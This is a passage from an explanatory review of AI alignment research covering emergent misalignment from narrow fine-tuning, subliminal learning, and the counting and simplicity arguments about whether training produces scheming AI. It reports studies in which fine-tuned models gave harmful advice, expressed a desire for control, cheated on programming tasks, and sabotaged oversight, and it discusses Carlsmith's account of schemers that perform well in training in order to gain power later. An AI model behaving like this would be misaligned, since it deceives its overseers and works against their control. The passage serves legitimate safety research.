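In the first row, the narrow solution (0, 2) also fits the coding requests perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach it because the shared feature is stronger. Real models may behave similarly. According to Drake and Eberstadt, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and has a lower loss.

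The third row also has a practical counterpart in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in standard tests at every mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was about coding. It gave them more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. In the two-weight version, a general question asked in a coding context is (2, 1), where the output is still 2.

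### A direction for a bad character

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the shared feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activity, whereas the flat directions we have described are in weight space.

They started with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o's activity and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity. Ten features had the strongest effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

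They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but that character also gives bad answers to other questions. They found the same effect with reinforcement learning. A reward carries very little information, so the model probably already had a representation of the broader behavior.

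Drake and Eberstadt tested the explanation in Qwen2.5 models, using a direction computed from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to a model that was not fine-tuned the same way produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%.

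But blocking a direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Random pushes didn't raise it. They think the optimizer overcompensated.

It is also unclear why insecure code in particular should strengthen this character. Moving the model's activity in the misaligned direction lowered the loss on both insecure code (slope −0.52) and secure code (slope −0.37). Most of the effect is therefore common to both, although only insecure code made the model noticeably misaligned.

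### Does fine-tuning undo safety training?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment. If that were the full explanation, fine-tuning should make a model without safety training only slightly more misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. Under reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so earlier safety training can offer some protection.

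If fine-tuning only removed the training that followed pretraining, the fine-tuned model should also answer like its pretrained version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the two question by question, scoring answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). On a message from someone who has had enough of their husband, the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder scored 68 and the version fine-tuned on insecure code scored 94. On "I feel bored", the pretrained model scored 97 and the fine-tuned one 83. Across the models and data sets they compared, the average correlation between pretrained and fine-tuned scores was only about 0.3.

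Some erosion does seem to happen. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity back toward its pretrained state by a similar amount whether the code was secure or insecure. But only some of these models became misaligned, so this erosion alone is not enough to cause misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how easily a misaligned model recovers. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They used a different model and different data, so their finding doesn't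 overturn the GPT-4o result, but it is a good reason to check answer lengths there too.

### Do low-rank adapters force the broad solution?

The original experiments on open models used low-rank adapters, which limit how the weights can change. Cundy (2025) argues in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that this limit could prevent the model from learning a specific coding habit, so strengthening an existing character would be the easiest way to lower the loss. The second row of the two-weight table shows an extreme case, where the coding weight can't change at all.

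If this is right, misalignment should be low at very small ranks, where the adapter can learn little, and low again at large ranks, where it can learn the habit itself. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, and misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50. But Cundy acknowledges that even at the peak it was only about 2%, that most of it came from two of the test questions, and that some remained at high ranks.

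Other experiments give conflicting results. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on several harmful data sets.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Insecure code | Misalignment peaked near rank 50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | 10.4% at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64, 0.3% with full fine-tuning |
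| Drake and Eberstadt | Bad medical advice | About 22% with full fine-tuning |
| *Trait-space Monitoring* | Several harmful data sets | Rose from rank 4 to rank 128; 17% to 37% with full fine-tuning |

The last two rows show that emergent misalignment doesn't require low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt also note that Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning in all their experiments, including those on insecure code. The limit on rank may still matter for some combinations of model and data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding without general misalignment, while bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that a model learns both together. This fits their results, but they found no good direct measure of this closeness. The peak in the first row also conflicts with the steady decline in the second, even though both experiments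 used insecure code and related models.

### Can another training schedule avoid misalignment?

If both broad and narrow solutions fit the fine-tuning data, a different path through weight space might end at a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tested this after measuring how misalignment changes with training loss.

Two Qwen models and Phi-4 were fine-tuned on data sets that included insecure code, bad advice in three fields, and chemistry answers written by people on an internet forum. In most cases, each time the training loss halved, answers to unrelated questions became more harmful by a similar amount. Even the chemistry answers with the most votes caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones, so data that look harmless are not always a clean control.

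For the schedule test, they repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate schedule and the length of the warmup. The learning rate fell smoothly in some runs, restarted partway through in others, and rose and fell in cycles in others. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, since a large gap could indicate a different kind of solution.

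On the 24 questions from the original research, the largest gap was about 17 points out of 100. But it shrank to about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. A real advantage should have shown up in the larger tests too, so most of the 17 points were probably noise. None of the schedules gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

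The test covered only one model and one data set, and Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adapters throughout. The loss curves were also similar across schedules, so the runs may not have reached very different solutions. In the kernel regime, gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the same solution whatever the schedule. If fine-tuning is close to that regime, we would expect roughly this negative result, and it doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare.

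Nearly narrow solutions exist. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's model wrote insecure code in about 11% of its responses, but almost none of its answers were broadly misaligned. In Cundy's experiment, the loss on unseen insecure code kept falling as the rank increased, while misalignment fell once the rank passed about 50. A lower loss goes with more misalignment when the rest of the method stays the same, but not necessarily when the method changes.

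### Which questions does fine-tuning affect?

Narrow fine-tuning causes more misalignment on some questions than on others, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning gives some indication of where it will be worse. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activity for each test question, measured it along 150 random directions, and fitted a simple regression to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning.

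On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. It worked about as well with activity from the pretrained model as with activity from the version trained to follow instructions. In one case, its typical error was 19.8 points, compared with 26.5 from predicting the average score for every question. Because the regression makes predictions about questions rather than training data, a developer can't use it to tell whether a new data set will cause misalignment. Its accuracy may also come partly from differences between topics, since any model is more likely to give a harmful answer on some topics than on others.

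Zhang and colleagues also tested whether overlap between training and test prompts helps determine where a change spreads. For each test question, they calculated how much of the network's activity lay in the 128 directions along which its activity on the training prompts varied most. The greater this overlap was before fine-tuning, the more fine-tuning shifted the activity on that question in the same way as on the training prompts.

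At the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in a middle layer but only 26% in the final layer. With random directions, it explained 3% and 4%. These results come from three combinations of model, training data and test questions. They concern the similarity of internal shifts, so they don't directly show that overlap causes harmful answers.

Two experiments on behavior support the idea that similarity to the training context matters. In *Conditional misalignment*, models showed more misalignment on prompts that resembled the coding data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behavior learned under one system prompt spread less widely the farther that prompt was from the model's default character. This relationship held across four behaviors and two models, but its strength varied between data sets.

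### Learning a preference from numbers

The connection between training data and behavior can be much less obvious than in emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from apparently meaningless data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student", which is the same model without the instructions, is then fine-tuned on these sequences. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

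Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student and teacher need the same starting weights. Suppose both start at θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step d that lowers its loss on some task. The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on other inputs. If g is the gradient of an output at θ₀, the teacher's step changed that output by about g·d, so imitating it moves the student along g by an amount proportional to g·d. The component of the student's move along d is then proportional to

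(g·d)²

which can't be negative. Since d points downhill on the teacher's task, the student's step can't raise the loss on that task, to first order, even if the inputs have nothing to do with it.

In the two-weight network, the teacher starts with weights (−1, 1) and learns to output 2 on the input (2, −1). This moves its weights to (1, 0), so it also outputs 2 on the input (2, 1). Students then learn to imitate the teacher's output on (2, 1) only.

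| Network | Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (2, −1), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | −3, then 2 |
| Student with the same start | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 1.6) | −3, then −1.2 |
| Student with another start | (2, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) | 3, then 1.2 |

The student with the same start as the teacher moves in the teacher's direction on an input it never trained on, while the other student moves the opposite way.

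The theorem covers the direction of the student's first step, but not the size of the effect or what happens later. In this example, the student gets 36% of the teacher's change on (2, −1), the square of the cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1). If that cosine were 0.01, imitating one output would transfer only 0.01% of the change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that alignment lasted in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

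The cat experiment also differs from the theorem because its teacher gets the preference from instructions, not from a change in its weights. The effect is fragile in open language models. Nief and colleagues tested a preference for wolves in the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Fine-tuning with adapters of rank 32 raised this to 50.4%, but with adapters of rank 256 it reached only 22.0%. The transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it weakened greatly when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training.

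*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences did not transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. In a comparison of optimizers, Adam reliably produced transfer, but plain SGD did not, even at a comparable training loss on the numbers. The optimizer can therefore determine whether a preference spreads.

### Which behaviors move together?

Behaviors that the fine-tuning data don't determine tend to change together when they already depend on the same features in the model. For example, a model's database code and its answer to a question about boredom can both depend on the character giving the answer, even though people may see no connection between them. Bird names and opinions about the modern world can both depend on the period in which that character lives. Connections can also be much more specific. With the number sequences, shuffling the numbers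 removes the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

Different kinds of bad training data seem to cause different kinds of bad behavior, rather than flipping a single switch from good to bad. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models that learned to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, yet scored zero on the main misalignment test.

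Drake and Eberstadt found a similar pattern inside Qwen2.5. They compared the misalignment directions produced by insecure code and by bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for general similarities in the model's activity, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. When they repeated the code training with different seeds, the resulting directions had cosines between 0.75 and 0.84 with each other. So each data set mostly moved the model in its own direction, with a small part in common.

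These connections can change during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took models from different stages of pretraining, fine-tuned them on insecure code, and found that how far misalignment spread depended on the stage. It suggests that the internal features behind this spread may suddenly break down or recover between stages.

People are not good at guessing the connections from the data alone. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behavior a data set would produce outside its own subject. The researchers were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 data sets, so the data often contain usable clues that the researchers missed.

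## Is the learned goal random relative to training-loss complexity?

The learned goal is not entirely random. Even when the training loss doesn't determine the goal, every run may learn the same one, and people may be able to predict which. A bias toward simple solutions can narrow the possibilities, but only if the possible goals differ in the kind of simplicity that training favors. The simplest goal also isn't always the intended one.

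### Three meanings of "random"

Someone who calls a learned goal random could mean any of these:

- The training loss doesn't determine the goal, because networks with different goals can reach the same loss.
- The goal varies between runs of the same training.
- Nobody can predict the goal before training.

The two-weight network shows that these claims are independent. In the table below, random starting weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

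| Training | Does the loss determine the output on (2, −1)? | Do runs agree? | Prediction before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (0, 0) | No | Yes | 1.2 |
| Random starts | No | No | Left turn in about a quarter of runs |
| Random starts, long training with weight decay | No | Yes | About 1.2 |
| Random starts, one example in 1,000 is (2, −1), training stops at t = 1 | Yes | No | Left turn in about a quarter of runs |

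So an output that the loss doesn't determine need not vary or be hard to predict. The last row shows that an output can also vary when the loss determines it, because training may stop too early.

Large networks show the same range of consistency across training runs. The image networks of Scimeca and colleagues relied mainly on nearly the same cues from every random start, while the hundred copies of BERT learned different rules.

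Whether a goal is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. In the test by Ye and colleagues, a language model predicted the side effects of training data better than researchers did. Even a goal that nobody can predict from the data may be the same in every training run, in which case a single run is enough to reveal it.

### Three measures of complexity

Whether a goal is random relative to training-loss complexity depends on how we measure complexity. We could use the weight norm or the description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network.

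Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, connect description length to volume. They group nearby networks that behave almost alike into one neighborhood and ask how often random starting weights would land in it. If they would land there once in 1,024 draws, specifying the neighborhood takes about 10 bits. When starting weights are normally distributed, a neighborhood has a short description if it is large and close to the origin, so description length depends on both volume and norm.

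For Pythia, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits.

The third measure is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Take the weights near a solution whose loss is within a tolerance ε of that solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set usually shrinks in proportion to

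ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Halving an already small error then costs about λ more bits. If the loss near the solution is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares.

The coefficient λ also gives the leading term of a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that n training examples justify specifying each weight to a precision of about 1/√n, which adds ½·log n per weight to the description length. The leading term is therefore (d/2)·log n for a model with d weights and no flat directions. With flat directions, it is λ·log n, which can be much smaller.

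The loss of the two-weight network, (2w₁ + w₂ − 2)², is a single square, so λ is 1/2 everywhere on the zero-loss line.

| Weights | Squared norm | Sum of absolute values | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), copies x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 2), doubles x₂ | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1/2 |
| (10, −18) | 424 | 28 | 1/2 |

Minimizing the squared norm selects (0.8, 0.4) and minimizing the sum of absolute values selects (1, 0), but the local learning coefficient doesn't single out a solution. The solution is therefore random relative to the local learning coefficient but fully determined by either of the other two measures.

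### A loss where the coefficient can choose

Lau and colleagues also give an example where the coefficient does differ between solutions, the loss w₁²w₂⁴. This loss is zero wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so two valleys cross at the origin. At a tolerance of 0.0001, with the other weight equal to 1, the valley at w₂ = 0 has a half-width of 0.1 and the valley at w₁ = 0 has a half-width of 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the half-widths are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the valley at w₂ = 0 goes from 10 times as wide as the other to 100 times as wide.

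Away from the origin, λ is 1/4 in the wide valley and 1/2 in the narrow one. At the origin it is 1/4, which fits the general rule in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) that a region's coefficient is the smallest local coefficient within it.

To see what this means for behavior, we can build a small network with this loss:

f = w₁·(w₂²x₁ + x₂)

Suppose x₂ is an emergency signal that stays off during training. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 0. When the signal comes on, the input is (0, 1) and the output is w₁. The network ignores the signal in the narrow valley, where w₁ = 0, but responds to it in the wide valley, where the response can be any number.

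The local learning coefficient favors the networks that respond, because w₂ needs little precision in them. It doesn't determine how strongly they respond, so a solution that is simple by this measure can still behave arbitrarily on an unfamiliar input.

### What Bayesian results say about training

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every weight setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting fits the data. In singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the local learning coefficient, a region of weight space around a solution has a cost of approximately

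n·(training loss) + λ·log n

and a lower cost means a higher probability. If two solutions have equal loss, the odds in favor of the simpler one grow roughly as n raised to the difference in λ. For the two valleys, that difference is 1/4, so 10,000 examples favor the wide valley by about 10 to 1, apart from a constant factor. A difference of 100 would give odds of 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1.

A simpler solution can even win with a higher loss. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple solution with an unintended goal and a more complex one with the intended goal and a lower loss. The simple one has the higher probability as long as

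n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

If the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the simple solution is favored up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the intended solution is favored, but only because its loss is lower. If the losses were equal, more data would strengthen the preference for the simple solution.

The formula leaves out terms that can matter. All solutions on the two-weight line have the same loss and the same λ, so the formula ranks them equally. But if each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, (0.8, 0.4) is about 10⁹² times as probable as (10, −18).

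A larger gap is that networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who helped develop the coefficient, says nobody has rigorously justified the step from one to the other.

Suppose we draw weights for the two-weight network at random and keep only those that fit the training example almost exactly. The resulting networks' outputs on (2, −1) have the same mean and spread as those of networks trained by gradient descent from random weights, because both methods leave the null-space part of the weights random. But weight decay and sign descent both change that spread, so the match depends on the training method.

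The evidence from larger networks is encouraging but indirect. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by taking small noisy steps around the trained weights, with a penalty that keeps them nearby. The estimate is

(n / log n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

In ResNet18, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. So the coefficient can reveal a difference between training methods that doesn't show up in the training loss.

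Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers learned to do linear regression from examples in their prompts. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. This resembles what Bayesian learning would do as the number of examples grows, but the study covers only one kind of task, and neither solution involves a goal.

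### Do random networks compute simple functions?

If simple functions take up more of weight space, a training method doesn't need to look for simplicity. It only needs to find a low loss without strongly favoring small regions. Scherlis and Belrose call this idea the volume hypothesis and summarize three studies related to it:

- Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew random weights until a network happened to fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.
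- Mingard and colleagues (2021) found evidence that SGD selects functions roughly as Bayesian learning would if it started from the functions that random networks compute.
- Teney and colleagues (2024) found that randomly initialized networks compute very simple functions.

Scherlis and Belrose add that overfit networks occupy smaller neighborhoods than networks that generalize. They reject the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples networks exactly as Bayesian learning would. They think it more realistic that training does this between separate low-loss regions but not within each one.

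Scherlis and Belrose also show how hard volumes are to measure. They build on the method of random directions that Huang and colleagues used to compare good and bad solutions, and find that the basic method will almost certainly underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because random directions rarely line up with the flattest ones. Sampling flat directions more often reduces the error. The underestimate makes the gap in volume that Huang and colleagues reported less secure, unless the error is about the same for good and bad solutions.

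The volume hypothesis attributes the bias toward simple functions to the architecture, which can change the most common solutions even in the two-weight problem. Suppose we again draw random weights and keep those that fit the data. In the ordinary linear model, the most common solutions lie near (0.8, 0.4) and use both inputs. In the squared-weight model, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the solutions cluster most sharply around (1, 0) and (0, 2), which each use only one input, because uᵢ and vᵢ often have similar sizes by chance and this makes βᵢ close to zero. Smaller random weights favor (1, 0) over (0, 2), because copying x₁ takes a squared weight norm of 1 and doubling x₂ takes 2.

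### Counting goals

Some researchers try to predict learned goals by counting how many would fit the training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument of this kind about "schemers", AI systems that understand their training and perform well in it to gain power later. It goes as follows:

1. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, reward itself or something closely correlated with them.
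2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because performing well in training helps it gain power to pursue that goal later.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn a high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step because it treats every possible system as equally likely. He compares this to guessing where Bob will eat by counting restaurants. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously unless we have a strong reason to rule it out. After considering other arguments too, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that the system pursues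 goals and understands its situation.

He also points out that training can overcome very long odds. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each gradient step rules out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps.

This calculation only helps if something in training separates the goals. If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward on every training input, more steps won't separate them unless the training procedure is biased toward one of them.

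### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

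19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

or about 10 to the power of 430 million. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalize to them. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting tells us nothing about which solution training will find, and they put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at 0.1% or less.

This objection is strong against counting functions as if they were equally likely, but weaker against counting weight settings. One commenter on the post points out that simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so a count of weight settings can predict that networks generalize. Another makes the same point with strings of bits. If a rule takes 3 bits to specify in a 10-bit string, the other 7 can have any values, so 128 strings give that rule. Only 4 strings give a rule that takes 8 bits, so a random string is 32 times as likely to give the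 simpler rule.

Commenters disagree about what remains of the argument after this correction. One asks what counting goals still adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still estimate the bias well. Another replies that unintended goals still outnumber intended ones under any reasonable weighting.

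The network with the emergency signal shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose we draw each of its two weights uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and keep the networks with a loss below 0.0001.

| Output when the signal comes on | Share of the networks we keep |
|---|---|
| Between −0.01 and 0.01 | 5% |
| Between 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.7% |
| Below −0.01 or above 0.01 | 95% |

Ignoring the signal is the most common single behavior, about seven times as common as a response near 0.5. But the many possible responses together are far more common. A bias toward simplicity can make one goal more likely than any other and still leave it unlikely overall, so the strength of the bias matters as much as its direction.

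### Which way of counting is right?

Any count also depends on what we treat as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the center, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint.

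Similarly, we can ask what share of the two-weight network's interpolating solutions turn the machine left on (2, −1).

| Way of choosing a solution | Share that turn left |
|---|---|
| w₁ drawn evenly from −10 to 10 | 52.5% |
| w₂ drawn evenly from −10 to 10 | 45% |
| Gradient descent from random weights | about 25% |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0% |

The first two rows are arbitrary ways to count the same line, while the last two describe actual training procedures. If we know how training determines the solution, we don't need to assume that all solutions are equally likely.

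A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any distribution not designed to favor them. The author replies with an example from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably give it no legs, but evolution produces legs easily because they are useful. The example shows that selection can make a rare outcome common, but not that training selects for friendly goals on inputs it never uses.

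Belrose and Pope also argue that we shouldn't count goals at all, because a goal is only a convenient description of behavior. A frog that snaps at flies is also snapping at small black dots, and there may be no fact about which it is after. This is a fair warning against imagining a separate part of the network that holds the goal. But training can leave behavior undetermined too. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents either went to it or ran past it, and we can observe which they did without assuming anything about their inner goals.

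### Simplicity on inputs outside the training data

The local learning coefficient usually measures complexity on the training distribution. But we could also consider how complex a network's behavior is on all inputs, including those not used in training, and this can change which solution counts as simplest.

For the network with the emergency signal, suppose we measure how precisely we have to set the weights to reproduce a given solution's outputs both with the signal off and with it on.

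| Solution | Behavior when the signal comes on | λ, training input only | λ, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 0 | Ignores it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₂ = 0 | Responds with output w₁ | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The order reverses because a network that responds to the signal now needs a precise value of w₁ to give the right response, and also needs w₂ near zero, while a network that ignores the signal needs only w₁ near zero.

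Simplicity over all inputs can therefore select among behaviors that the training loss doesn't distinguish, but it doesn't always do so. In the two-weight network, adding the input (2, −1) to this measure raises λ from 1/2 to 1 for every solution on the line, so the solutions remain tied.

Training might favor this kind of simplicity even though it never uses the other inputs, because the same weights control the output on all inputs. This is probably part of why a network trained on 992 sums can add other numbers. Weight decay has a similar effect in the network with the signal, since it eventually shrinks w₁ to zero.

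The simplest behavior is the intended one only if the designer wanted something simple. Ordinary addition is much simpler than a list of 992 correct answers followed by arbitrary ones. But going to the corner of a maze may be simpler than finding the cheese, and ignoring an emergency signal is simpler than responding to it correctly.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be a hard case, because following them requires many exceptions and subtle distinctions. A shortcut that works on most training inputs could be much simpler. They argue that training could settle on such a shortcut even if only the intended behavior had the lowest possible loss.

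Carlsmith gives a reason to think the difference in complexity might be small. An advanced model will already have concepts such as honesty and reward, because it needs them to understand the world. To make one of them its goal, training only has to add a pointer to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one bit per weight, that would be 50 weights in a model with a trillion, so even the simplest possible goal would save very few weights.

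By comparison, Carlsmith estimates that a schemer might spend 0.1% of its computation on deciding to perform well in training, which would count against scheming. He presents these estimates as rough guesses. He also doubts that training would produce a very simple goal with no connection to the training tasks, such as maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe.

If the difference is that small, simplicity alone would hardly favor one goal over another. What the model learned first, and which concepts its training tasks used most, would probably matter more.
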